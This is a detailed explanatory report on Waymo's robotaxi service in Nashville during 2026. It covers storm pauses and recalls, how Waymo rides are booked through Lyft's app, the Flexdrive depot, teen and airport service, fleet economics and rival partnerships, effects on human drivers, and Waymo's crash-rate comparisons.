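Five days later, Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the suspension would start at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year. Waymo called the decision proactive, while Mayor Daniel Lurie said the company had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), so it is unclear who proposed it. City officials were also asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel.

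On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, neither related to floods. Each covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Caution or a failed fix

The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* argued in May that the software patch "didn't work". It dates the patch to less than two weeks before the Atlanta storm, but Waymo had applied the restrictions a month before the storm. It also mistakes these restrictions for a repair to the cars' behaviour around water. The article blames Waymo's reliance on maps and hand-written rules, and contrasts this with the British company Wayve, whose system learns from driving data. That approach may prove to be an advantage, but the article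 offers no evidence that Wayve's cars handle floods better.

Its main point holds despite these errors. Waymo introduced the restrictions to keep cars away from dangerous water, but several cars in Atlanta reached it anyway. If those streets were too slow for the recall to cover, the restrictions were too narrow.

The case for caution depends on when Waymo paused:

| City | Pause | Had a car already got stuck there? |
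|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Late April | Yes |
| Atlanta | After the storm of 20 May | Yes |
| Austin, Dallas and Houston | By 21 May | None reported |
| Nashville | By 22 May | None reported |
| San Francisco | 18 November | Yes |
| San Francisco | 23 November | Yes, in the previous storm |

Waymo deserves credit for giving up about a week of rides in Nashville when no local failure had been reported. The first pauses in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco are much harder to call cautious, because they came after cars were already in trouble. Pausing a whole city is a cruder version of the interim remedy, and it too depends on somebody seeing the flood coming. A sudden storm like Atlanta's could catch the Nashville cars too.

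Pauses also affect riders. In the June announcement, James Brown, president of the National Federation of the Blind of Tennessee, praised Waymo for ending a lifetime of depending on other people for rides, which he has to do again when the service stops for a storm.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg that a pause was "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. In the long term, Smith said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Smith expected this to require more simulation and a lot of driving in bad weather, probably with people supervising.

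## Waymo cars on the Lyft app, the depot and the airport, September to December 2026

Lyft's customers in Nashville could get a Waymo through the Lyft app from 9 September 2026, about eleven weeks after Waymo opened its own app to everyone in the city. By the end of October, Waymo had let teenagers ride alone, started airport trips and widened its service area. In November, Lyft said many more cars were coming, but neither company said how many Nashville already had.

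### One ride from request to drop-off

Suppose a Lyft customer wants to go from a restaurant in Germantown to a concert on Broadway. Based mostly on the instructions that Lyft gives its Nashville riders, the trip works like this:

1. Before a first driverless ride, the customer opens the profile page in the Lyft app, selects "Autonomous vehicles" in the ride settings and agrees to Waymo's terms of service.
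2. The customer requests a Standard, Priority Pickup, Wait & Save or Extra Comfort ride. Lyft can match any of these with a Waymo if one is available.
3. If the match is a Waymo, the customer can accept it, or decline and wait for a human driver.
4. When the car arrives, the customer taps "Unlock car" to open the door and then "Start ride" to set off.
5. On the way, the customer can change the temperature or the music, and can reach a member of staff through the Lyft app or the Waymo screen in the car.
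6. The car stops at the destination. To get out sooner, the customer taps "Pull over" in the app or on the screen.

The "Start ride" button lets passengers confirm that everyone is in before the car moves off, which a human driver would normally check. When a passenger presses "Pull over", the car looks for the closest place where they can get out, so it may not stop immediately. On Broadway on a Friday night, that place might be some way ahead. For emergencies, Lyft offers the same tools as on its other rides, including location sharing and a link to the security company ADT.

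Both ends of the trip must be inside the service area, according to Engadget's *Lyft is now offering Waymo rides in Nashville*. Tamburin and Muller named Antioch, Bellevue and Madison as places the cars had not yet reached, so Lyft would have to send a human driver to take a customer home to Antioch from a concert inside the service area.

The four ride types differ less when Lyft sends a Waymo, because Waymo's Nashville fleet consists of Jaguar I-PACEs. Extra Comfort normally buys a newer, roomier car and Wait & Save offers a lower fare for a longer wait, but customers who choose either could get the same kind of car.

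### Opting in or opting out

Lyft's instructions start with opting in, but news reports gave the impression that every Lyft customer was included unless they objected. Tamburin and Muller wrote that someone using Lyft "might automatically get a Waymo", and Engadget reported that riders could opt out entirely. Byrom (2026), who did not want a driverless ride, gave the same advice about opting out in *Waymo Partners With Lyft Rideshare Service In Nashville*.

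Lyft's version is more reliable because Lyft runs the setting. The reports are consistent with it if a customer opts in once and Lyft then matches rides automatically. Lyft's list of common questions supports this reading, since it covers both opting in and opting out. A customer who has never agreed to Waymo's terms should therefore get only human drivers. A customer who has agreed can decline a particular Waymo or turn the setting off.

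It is less clear how strongly Lyft promotes the setting. If the app asks customers to accept the terms while they are booking, many will do so without much thought, and they may well feel that their first Waymo was assigned automatically.

### Which app gets the car

Both apps use the same fleet, as the companies had promised in 2025. A robotaxi can serve a Waymo customer on one trip and a Lyft customer on the next, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Lyft riders in Nashville can now be matched with Waymo robotaxis*. Lyft's Jeremy Bird said the factors that decide where a car goes include location, distance and available supply.

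When only one car is left and a customer on each app wants it, giving it to the Waymo customer allows both to travel, because Lyft can send its own customer a human driver. Waymo's app has no human drivers, so its customer would otherwise have to wait. A system designed to serve as many people as possible would therefore tend to favour Waymo's app when cars are short, which would make a Waymo hardest to get through Lyft at the busiest times.

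It is unknown whether the companies do this. They still have not published a priority rule, a limit on how many cars Lyft's customers can use at once, or the share of trips that comes from each app. Lyft promises its customers a Waymo only "if available", which does not indicate what share of the rides they get.

### Fares and areas on the two apps

The Next Web reported that a Waymo on Lyft costs no more than the same type of ride with a human driver. Waymo charges its own rates on its own app, and no one has published a comparison of the two apps' prices for the same Nashville trip.

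If Waymo's own fares were still higher than ordinary ride-hailing fares, as outlets reported they were in April, a ride in the same kind of car would have been cheaper through Lyft. This comparison is rough, because the April figures were weak and Waymo may have changed its prices since. Lyft customers also cannot count on getting a Waymo, which matters to anyone who wants a ride without a driver.

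| | Waymo's app | Lyft's app |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo rides open to everyone | 25 June | 9 September |
| What can arrive | A Waymo | A Waymo or a human driver |
| Fare | Waymo's own rates | Same as a human-driven Lyft of that type |
| Area for Waymo rides | About 60 square miles in April, about 80 in late October | Central Nashville, with no published size |
| Airport trips by Waymo | Selected riders from 13 October | Still to come on 5 November |

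The two apps may have offered driverless rides in the same areas at the launch. Lyft's areas were Downtown and Broadway, North Nashville and Germantown, East Nashville, Midtown and South Nashville. Waymo's April list also included Music Row, 12 South and Inglewood, but these could fall under Lyft's broader headings. Many people count Inglewood as part of East Nashville, for example. Human drivers on Lyft continued to serve the whole city.

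### What Nashville was first at

Nashville was the first city where people could book Waymo's driverless cars through both Waymo's app and Lyft's, according to Axios. This doesn't count the 2019 trial in Phoenix, because the vans there seem to have had safety drivers.

Riders in Phoenix had been able to hail a Waymo through either Waymo's app or Uber's since 2023, so Alvarez was wrong to call Nashville the first market where an outside ride-hailing app offered the cars alongside Waymo's own app. But Waymo ended the Phoenix arrangement with Uber earlier in 2026, and in Austin and Atlanta its cars were available only through Uber. Nashville therefore appears to have been the only American city where people could choose between two apps to hail a Waymo when Lyft's service began.

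### The depot on Ellery Court

Flexdrive's depot, where the cars go between trips, is in a former postal processing centre at 230 Ellery Court, near Nashville International Airport, as Ross (2026) reported in the Nashville Business Journal. The building opened in 1995, stands on five acres and has 83,043 square feet of space, which the companies round to 80,000.

Lyft leases the depot from an affiliate of the property investor Stonelake Capital Partners, which bought it in February 2025 for about $10.4 million. Flexdrive's chief executive, John Parks, would not disclose the cost of the conversion. City records showed $861,623 in electrical permits for the chargers by mid-April. That figure excludes the offices, service areas and structural work, so the total must be higher. Parks said the site needed enough space and electrical power and had to be close to the service area.

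Flexdrive divided the work into three phases. It had installed the first bay of chargers by April, as public rides were starting. The second phase covered offices, break rooms and service areas, and the third covered more chargers, for a total of 42 charging stalls. The third phase depended on Nashville Electric Service upgrading the power supply.

**A car's visit to the depot.** The companies have not published a schedule for these visits, but the building and the jobs there suggest the likely steps. A car comes in through the larger doors and up the ramps that Flexdrive planned for the old loading docks. Staff plug it in, because the Jaguar cannot do that itself. They also clean the cabin and inspect the car for damage and wear. If they find a fault, a technician repairs it. Otherwise, the car goes back out once it has enough charge or waits until demand picks up.

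Charging is the step most likely to cause a queue. If Nashville had 300 cars and each needed an hour on a charger every day, charging them all would take a little over seven hours with one car in each of the 42 stalls. Each charger has two ports, so the time could be nearly half that if both ports can charge a car at full speed. Either way, a large share of the cars could not all charge at once after the evening rush.

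Parks also plans smaller sites around the service area for quick cleaning and charging. A car in Inglewood could go to a nearby site instead of driving empty across the city to Ellery Court and back. Parks gave no locations or opening dates.

Flexdrive planned more than 70 full-time jobs in Nashville, including technicians, operations managers and service coordinators. By 14 April, 32 people had signed offers, and half of them were Lyft drivers. Parks said the first person hired, Jonathan, had driven on Lyft for more than ten years and was now an operations lead.

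These jobs benefit the people who get them, but there are not many. If drivers filled half of all 70 posts, 35 would have jobs, and the Tennessee Drivers' Union alone has roughly 400 members. Each depot worker looks after many cars, so the number of jobs will not grow as fast as the fleet. If 70 people each worked five days a week across three daily shifts, only about 17 would be at work at any time.

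*Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* (Byrom, 2026) gave the depot's opening date as 12 October, a week in advance. No later report confirms that it opened that day, but nothing suggests a delay. On 13 October, Byrom drove past the airport and saw too many Waymos to count. Some may have been using the new depot nearby, but airport rides began the same day and could equally explain the cars.

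It is also unclear where Flexdrive looked after the cars before October. Parks called Ellery Court the fleet's "long-term home", which implies that the cars had a temporary one first. The first chargers at Ellery Court were ready in April, so part of the building may have been in use since then. *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* (Tessier, 2026) dates Flexdrive's work on the Nashville fleet only from June, two months after the first public rides.

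### Teenagers riding alone

On 22 September, Waymo opened its Nashville service to people aged 13 to 17. A teenager's account must be linked to a parent's or guardian's, and that adult can follow the trip and automatically gets a receipt. Specially trained support staff handle calls from these riders. Williams reports in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17* that Phoenix was the only other place where Waymo carried unaccompanied minors.

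Waymo said the service area for teenagers was 50 square miles, compared with about 60 for the whole service in April, but didn't explain the difference. Teenagers may have had a smaller zone, or Waymo may have remeasured or changed the whole area since April.

The service can help families. Amy Huffman, whose son Asher tried it early, said it was "a huge help" when he stayed late at school or went to a concert downtown. Waymo chose and published her comment, so it doesn't show how typical the Huffmans are.

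Waymo also cited research on summer interns that it did with the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley, in the Phoenix area, and the Legacy Institute. The share of interns reporting stress fell from 86 per cent to 43 per cent once they had Waymo rides for their commute. Waymo's announcement did not give the number of interns or mention a comparison group. One would also expect dependable rides with a human driver to reduce stress.

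A teenager riding alone in a driverless car has no stranger in the car, which many parents will prefer, but also no adult to help if something goes wrong. During the Atlanta flood in May, the app told one stranded passenger to expect a 54-minute wait for roadside help. A 13-year-old in that position could speak to a trained person remotely but would be alone in the car. Tennessee's 2017 Act makes an adult who travels with a child responsible for the child's seat belt, and on these trips there may be no adult.

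### The airport and Green Hills

Waymo started serving Nashville International Airport (BNA) on 13 October, after testing there since at least April. Byrom (2026) reported in *Waymo Officially Begins Service At BNA* that only selected riders could book these trips at first, with everyone else to follow. Cars picked up and dropped off riders at the D1 kerb of the airport's Ground Transportation Center. Akers (2026) reported the expansion on 14 October in *Waymo Robotaxi Service Expands to BNA*.

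At first, airport trips seem to have been available only through Waymo's app. Lyft said on 5 November that they should be available soon, according to Tessier. Lyft presumably meant for its own customers, since Waymo had already been taking selected riders of its own there for three weeks. There is no report that, by early December, Lyft had added the airport or Waymo had opened it to everyone.

A robotaxi may also be a slow way to get to the airport. Drivers normally take Interstate 40 between downtown and the airport, but Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on Nashville's freeways and had to use ordinary streets. Averaging 25 mph instead of 50 over a trip of about eight miles would add nearly ten minutes. Some passengers will not mind, but the delay is a disadvantage for anyone with a flight to catch.

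At the end of October, Waymo enlarged its service area to about 80 square miles. Nashville Post's *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas* (2026) dates the news to 28 October. Green Hills, south-west of downtown, is largely residential and has a major shopping mall, so the expansion made the service more useful for everyday errands. It is unclear whether Lyft's customers could use the whole larger area straight away.

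### How many cars

Expanding from 60 to 80 square miles increases the service area by a third, so Waymo would need a third more cars to keep the same number per square mile.

Neither company has published a count of its Nashville cars since the service opened with "around a couple dozen" in April. Reports in September and October of "hundreds" of cars described how many the depot would handle, and the number on the road may have been far lower. On 5 November, Lyft's chief financial officer, Michael Brous, said the company expected the Nashville fleet to grow significantly by the end of 2026, according to Tessier. Without a starting number, it is unclear how many cars that would add.

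Waymo's recalls give a rough check on the size of its Nashville fleet. They covered all of its driverless cars nationwide, which rose from at most 3,791 in May to 4,488 in late November, an increase of about 700 or more. Fleets in other cities were growing too, so several hundred additional cars in Nashville would have been a large part of that increase, unless Waymo moved cars from elsewhere. Waymo may have had a few hundred cars in Nashville by early December, but the evidence does not establish it.

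Future growth may come from the Ojai, a robotaxi built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and fitted with Waymo's sixth-generation equipment in Arizona. Observers had spotted more than 950 of them at the Arizona plant by mid-August. Alvarez expected the Ojai to reach Nashville eventually, but Waymo has not announced it for the city. Flexdrive's technicians would first have to learn to maintain a second type of car.

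## What Waymo and Lyft each gain, compared with Waymo's other partners

A robotaxi costs Waymo almost as much on an idle day as on a busy one, because Waymo pays for the car, its sensors and its depot space either way. Each extra trip therefore lowers the average cost per trip. Lyft's app helps Waymo most when it brings riders at times when the cars would otherwise sit idle. Lyft also earns money from looking after the cars, whichever app riders use.

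### A worked example of utilisation

Neither company publishes what a Nashville car costs to run, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a car costs Waymo $200 a day before it carries anyone, including the fee for fleet management. Each trip adds $3 for electricity and wear, takes half an hour and brings in a $16 fare. The car is available for 20 hours a day.

With Waymo's app alone, the car makes 16 trips, so it is busy for 8 of its 20 hours. The fixed $200 is $12.50 a trip. Adding the $3 brings the cost to $15.50, which leaves Waymo 50 cents a trip, or $8 a day.

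If Lyft's customers take nine more trips a day during the idle hours, the fixed cost falls to $8 a trip and the total cost to $11. Waymo would make a profit of $125 a day if Lyft charged nothing for finding those customers. If Lyft keeps a quarter of each of those nine fares, it takes $36 a day and leaves Waymo with $89.

Some of those nine customers might have used Waymo's app if Lyft had not offered the cars. If four would have, the car makes only 21 trips in total. Waymo gains five trips but pays commission on nine, and its profit falls to $37.

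| | Waymo's app only | Lyft adds nine trips, no commission | Lyft adds nine trips and takes a quarter of the fare | Four of the nine moved from Waymo's app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a day | 16 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Cost per trip, including commission | $15.50 | $11.00 | $12.44 | $14.24 |
| Waymo's profit a day | $8 | $125 | $89 | $37 |

If seven of the nine had only switched from Waymo's app to Lyft's, Waymo would lose $2 a day by serving Lyft's customers. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of those customers are new to Waymo. A visitor who already has Lyft and has never downloaded Waymo's app probably is, but a resident who has used Waymo since April and finds the same car cheaper on Lyft is not. The companies have not published the commission or how many customers they share.

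Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made a similar case for ride-hailing apps a year before the Nashville deal. He argued that Uber could offer "high utilization" of expensive fleets with a mixture of robotaxis and human drivers at peak times (Fortune, 2024). The human drivers matter because demand is uneven. If a city needs 100 cars on a normal afternoon and 300 on a Friday night, a company with only robotaxis must either buy 300 and leave most of them idle most of the week, or buy 100 and keep people waiting on Fridays. An app with both can keep 100 robotaxis busy and let drivers cover the rest.

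Khosrowshahi later told investors that Waymo's cars completed more rides a day than 99 per cent of Uber's human drivers, according to Mathews. A robotaxi can work around the clock, while many drivers work for only a few hours, so the comparison doesn't prove high utilisation. A car that makes one trip an hour for 20 hours completes more rides than a driver who makes two an hour for eight, even though the driver is busier.

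### What Waymo gets

Axios pointed out that Waymo gets extra riders from Lyft without giving up its brand or direct relationship with customers. Waymo pays no commission when riders book directly, and it would keep those riders if the partnership ended.

Waymo also avoids building and staffing a depot. In Lyft's 2025 announcement, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gave Flexdrive's fleet management as the reason for choosing Lyft and did not mention Lyft's app. TBPN Digest's *Lyft CEO David Risher on record bookings, Waymo partnership in Nashville* (2026), a summary of an interview with Lyft's chief executive, says Waymo wants to hand over both fleet work and the search for customers so that it can concentrate on safety and driving technology. This is Lyft's account, and only the part about fleet work fits what Waymo has done. Waymo opened its own app first, so it probably did not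 want to leave the search for customers to Lyft.

How much money the arrangement saves Waymo is unknown because Alphabet does not disclose Waymo's results separately. In 2024, CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app* reported that people believed Waymo was responsible for most of a $2.15 billion operating loss in Alphabet's "Other Bets" division. Waymo has grown a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to its current finances, but it shows why Waymo would want to avoid idle cars.

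### What Lyft gets

According to Tessier, Lyft earns money in Nashville from rides booked through its app and from fees tied to the availability of the cars its staff look after. The fees allow Lyft to earn money from a robotaxi even if none of its own customers ride in it, which helps to answer a question the companies left open in 2025.

A clean, charged car that waits all night for a rider is fully available, but its utilisation is zero. If the fee depends only on availability, Lyft still earns it and Waymo bears the cost of the empty hours. Lyft's Jeremy Bird has put high utilisation first among the company's goals, but the reported fee directly rewards Lyft only for keeping cars ready. Its interest in keeping them busy comes mainly from its own app. The contract may include a bonus for utilisation, but neither company has mentioned one.

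Fleet work is also a hedge for Lyft, because Flexdrive's older business is renting cars to ride-hailing drivers. If robotaxis leave those drivers less work, fewer of them will have to rent a car, and Flexdrive will need other vehicles to maintain.

### Nashville in Lyft's accounts

Lyft's second-quarter results don't show whether its Nashville business makes money. Lyft (2026) wrote that its fleet operations there "officially began in June and are running smoothly", but gave no figures for revenue, fee per car, depot budget or utilisation. The quarter included at most a month of fleet income and no Waymo rides on Lyft's app.

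The third quarter included the first three weeks of those rides. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026), a summary of Lyft's filing, reports the September launch and the opening of the depot in October, but again gives no revenue figure for Nashville. Lyft had revenue of $1.82 billion and a net loss of $9.7 million. A $117.9 million charge for legal, tax and regulatory matters was large enough to account for the loss. The total value of bookings rose 17 per cent to $5.6 billion.

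Nashville is too small to show up in numbers like these. If it had 300 Waymos making 18 trips a day each, they would make about 490,000 trips in a quarter. Lyft reported 262 million rides in the second quarter, so those trips would add about 0.2 per cent even if all of them went through Lyft's app. This could reasonably explain the missing figures, but without them investors have to rely on Lyft's own claim that the model works.

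Investors showed no obvious enthusiasm for the launch. 24/7 Wall St. lists Lyft among the biggest fallers on 9 September, the day Waymo's cars joined its app, but gives no reason for the fall, which may have had nothing to do with Nashville.

### Three ways to share the work

Waymo has divided the work differently in other cities. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can get a Waymo only through Uber, which oversees the fleet with a company called Avomo, according to Vimal (2026). Waymo chose Moove, which manages electric vehicle fleets, for Miami and the car rental company Avis for Dallas. Like Avomo, neither has a ride-hailing app, so Waymo has to find riders itself in those cities.

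| | Uber in Austin and Atlanta | Moove and Avis in Miami and Dallas | Lyft in Nashville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where riders book | Uber's app only | Waymo's app | Waymo's app or Lyft's |
| Who looks after the cars | Uber, with Avomo | Moove or Avis | Flexdrive |
| Human drivers on the same app | Yes | No | On Lyft's app only |
| What Waymo would have to replace if the partner left | The app and the fleet manager | The fleet manager | The fleet manager and some riders |

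Like Uber, Lyft supplies Waymo with both riders and fleet management, the latter through Flexdrive. The main difference is that riders in Nashville can also use Waymo's own app.

One advantage of Uber's arrangement is that Waymo could start with an app that many people in Austin already used. Less than four months after the launch, about 100 Waymo cars were on the road there, according to Fortune (2025). The Nashville service opened with a couple of dozen. Waymo decides how fast to add cars, so the size of the Austin fleet was not entirely due to Uber, but having many potential riders from the start makes it less risky to add cars quickly.

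Moove and Avis are simpler partners because they have no reason to care which app a rider uses, and Waymo pays no commission on the fares. But they cannot send riders to idle cars when demand is low, so Waymo has to attract those riders itself, for example through lower fares or advertising.

### The break with Uber

Waymo and Uber ended their Phoenix arrangement in 2026, after nearly three years. Vimal dates the end to May, but the news came out on 29 June, when both companies confirmed that the cars were no longer on Uber's app. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo and Uber close chapter on robotaxi partnership in Phoenix, AZ*, Waymo said the cars were back in its own fleet.

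The Next Web's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after nearly three years* reports that Waymo needed Uber least in Phoenix, because its own app already worked there, and that Uber regarded the pilot as a stepping stone to Austin and Atlanta.

Uber's partnership with Waymo in those two cities is now in doubt as well. In July, Uber disclosed that Waymo had given notice it would launch its own app there in January 2028. The existing cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed leaving the partnership altogether. Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.9 per cent.

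The notice also frees Uber to offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta once Waymo's app arrives there, and a spokesperson said Uber would be prepared to do so. Uber has many candidates, including Wayve and Avride, and a deal for up to 50,000 robotaxis built by the carmaker Rivian.

The split probably has other causes besides control of the customer. The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) mentions several complaints from Uber about safety and reliability, and Vimal describes tension over how governments should regulate driverless cars. Lyft could eventually make the same complaints, because flooding and software recalls interrupt the service whichever app riders use.

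If Waymo carries out its plan and the cars stay on Uber, then from January 2028 Austin and Atlanta will work much like Nashville, at least for a few months. The plan is good evidence that Waymo prefers using both its own app and a partner's to depending on the partner's alone. It is less clear that Waymo wants to keep the partner's app in the long run, since it used both in Phoenix and then dropped Uber.

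### Whether Lyft is Waymo's ideal partner

Axios wrote in September that Lyft was emerging as Waymo's "ideal" partner because it is smaller than Uber and more willing to work behind the scenes. The article quotes Bird but nobody from Waymo. Mawakana had called Lyft "an ideal partner for expanding to Nashville" a year earlier, but in a joint announcement, where companies tend to praise each other.

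Lyft suits Waymo in Nashville because it fills some of the cars' idle hours, runs the depot and lets Waymo build its own business. But Waymo could get much of this elsewhere. Moove or Avis could look after the cars, and Waymo's own app was already attracting riders before Lyft's joined. Lyft's smaller size makes it less threatening to Waymo, but also means it has fewer riders to send.

Lyft is also a competitor. In Nashville, it sells rides to the same people as Waymo does. Elsewhere, it is working with Waymo's rivals:

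- In Atlanta, Lyft began a pilot with May Mobility in September 2025, using self-driving Toyota Sienna minivans with a safety driver on board.
- In Dallas, it planned a service with the driving technology company Mobileye for 2026 at the earliest, Smart Cities Dive reported.
- In London, it is testing cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi business of the Chinese company Baidu.

Waymo already operates in Atlanta and Dallas and plans to enter London, so these projects make Lyft its competitor in all three cities. Lyft also planned autonomous shuttles with Benteler, an Austrian manufacturer, according to Transport Topics' *Lyft Delivers Strong Bookings Outlook, Easing Concerns*.

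These partners give Lyft some protection nationally, but none could quickly replace Waymo in Nashville, where every driverless car on Lyft's app is a Waymo. If Waymo left, Lyft would still have its lease and a building full of chargers, but no robotaxis to charge there. Flexdrive could use some of the space for electric rental cars or another company's robotaxis, but that would take time.

Waymo could give up Lyft's app more easily than any other part of the deal. As more people in Nashville download Waymo's app, the cars will have fewer idle hours for Lyft to fill, and more of Lyft's trips will be ones that Waymo could have sold directly. Lyft's fleet management becomes more valuable as the number of cars grows, and replacing it would mean moving hundreds of vehicles to another depot. But managing the fleet may not protect Lyft's access to riders. Uber oversees the fleets in Austin and Atlanta,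 and Waymo still decided to end Uber's exclusive access to riders there.

Lyft needs this partnership to succeed more than Waymo does. Bird told Axios that Lyft wanted to prove the model in Nashville "and then take it to scale", but there is no sign yet of a second city. Waymo had not settled on a favourite arrangement in August 2025, when Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo engineering executive, said it was "too early to say" what it had learned from its partnerships. Since then, Waymo has moved away from relying on Uber, but it has not committed to Lyft outside Nashville.

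### What happens to human drivers

Lyft says robotaxis will enlarge the market and that drivers will share in the growth. When the Nashville cars joined the app, Yuko Yamazaki, whom The Next Web describes as Lyft's head of drivers, said the company was strongest when autonomous vehicles and human drivers "grow side by side".

TBPN Digest's *Lyft posts best earnings ever* (2025) reported that Lyft has 1.5 to 1.6 million drivers and considers them essential because there are not yet enough robotaxis to meet demand. That is plainly true today, with only about 4,500 driverless Waymos in the country. But this part of the argument depends on a shortage of cars that Waymo is working hard to end.

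Lyft's best evidence comes from San Francisco. Its rides in the part of the city where robotaxis operate grew by about 20 per cent in a year, compared with 12 per cent for the company as a whole. This is evidence against the fear that robotaxis quickly take most of a rival's business, but it does not show that they caused the growth. Lyft chose San Francisco as its example because the city had the strongest growth of any of its markets with robotaxis, and the company also credits an insurance reform in California and the football World Cup with raising demand. Some of the additional rides may have been in taxis, which Lyft had recently added to its San Francisco app. The company-wide figure includes bike hire, and Lyft did not say whether the San Francisco figure does.

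More rides also do not guarantee more work for each driver. If rides rise by 20 per cent while the number of drivers rises by 30 per cent, the average driver gets about 8 per cent fewer trips. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told investors in August 2025 that "drivers want to be paid more, riders want to pay less".

The Next Web disagreed, writing that the growth of robotaxis could eventually reduce the need for human drivers, and the Tennessee Drivers' Union fears the same. Whether they are right depends on how many robotaxi trips are new rather than taken from human drivers. Suppose people in Nashville take 20,000 ride-hailing trips a day, all with human drivers, and Waymo then adds 300 cars that make 5,400 trips a day. If cheaper or more pleasant rides increase the total to 22,000, human drivers are left with 16,600, a loss of 17 per cent. For them to lose no trips, the total would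 have to grow by 27 per cent.

The timing of the trips could make this worse. Waymo benefits most when Lyft fills a car's idle hours, such as a quiet Tuesday afternoon, but human drivers are also short of passengers then and would lose some of them to Waymo. Drivers would still be in demand on Friday nights, on the interstates and in places such as Antioch that the robotaxis do not reach. Someone who drives a few hours at the weekend might therefore notice little change, while someone who relies on driving full-time could lose a good part of the week's income.

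There are no published figures on what has happened to drivers' trips or pay in Nashville since September. Lyft could settle much of the argument by comparing how drivers' hourly earnings changed in central Nashville after the Waymos arrived with how they changed in parts of the city the cars do not serve.

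## What the crash records show, and how far they apply to Nashville

In April 2026, when its Nashville cars took their first public riders, Waymo told the city that its driving had led to "a 13 fold reduction" in crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 170 million miles. On 25 June, Waymo put the reduction at 94 per cent and wrote that "that standard carries into every mile we drive in Tennessee". Both figures are based on miles driven in other cities. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those cities, but they support only a prediction about Nashville.

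### From 13-fold to 95 per cent

A 13-fold reduction means about 92 per cent fewer crashes, the figure Waymo used in its own update on the same 170 million miles. The 94 per cent figure came from Waymo (2026), which covered 220 million miles to the end of March. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the latest rise, to 95 per cent.

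These changes rest on very few crashes. Waymo's safety page, with data to the end of June, shows 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. That works out at three crashes instead of 58. The figures to March work out at three instead of 50. The percentage rose because the cars drove another 51 million miles without a fourth serious-injury crash.

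With only three crashes, chance could have affected the result. A standard statistical calculation puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent. The count may also change, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" until it receives the report.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including many minor ones. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars drove with no human driver. It calculates the human rate from police records and state estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

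A fair comparison has to count crashes the same way for Waymo and human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car counts as one crashed vehicle, so Waymo counts both vehicles in a crash between two human drivers. Counting that as one crash would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

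Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, for an average of four. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with 5.2 instead. Waymo makes this adjustment for small areas of each city. It also excludes freeway driving from both its own figures and the human ones, which suits Nashville because the service there does not use freeways.

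NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so 68 recorded crashes would mean about 100 actual ones. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage over human drivers.

The adjustment does not account for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, when robotaxis may do a larger share of their driving than ordinary cars do. This would make Waymo look worse in the comparison, but it can't be corrected using the state mileage figures because they are annual averages.

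### Five cities, without Nashville

The comparison covers 271.3 million miles. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes, human drivers | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Fewer injury crashes of any severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 65% |
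| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 82% |

Waymo had earlier left Atlanta out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there, but it added the city in June 2026 with 5.4 million miles. If 300 cars in Nashville each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover that distance in four months.

Human drivers' crash rate in San Francisco is nearly four times the rate in Phoenix, so nobody can apply one city's figure to Nashville. The reduction in injury crashes is more consistent, at least 65 per cent in all five areas, which is a good reason to expect a large reduction in Nashville too. Atlanta is probably the closest match, as another Southern city with sudden storms, but it has the fewest miles driven.

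The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the figure was 88 compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. A car that brakes well can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

### Who checks the figures

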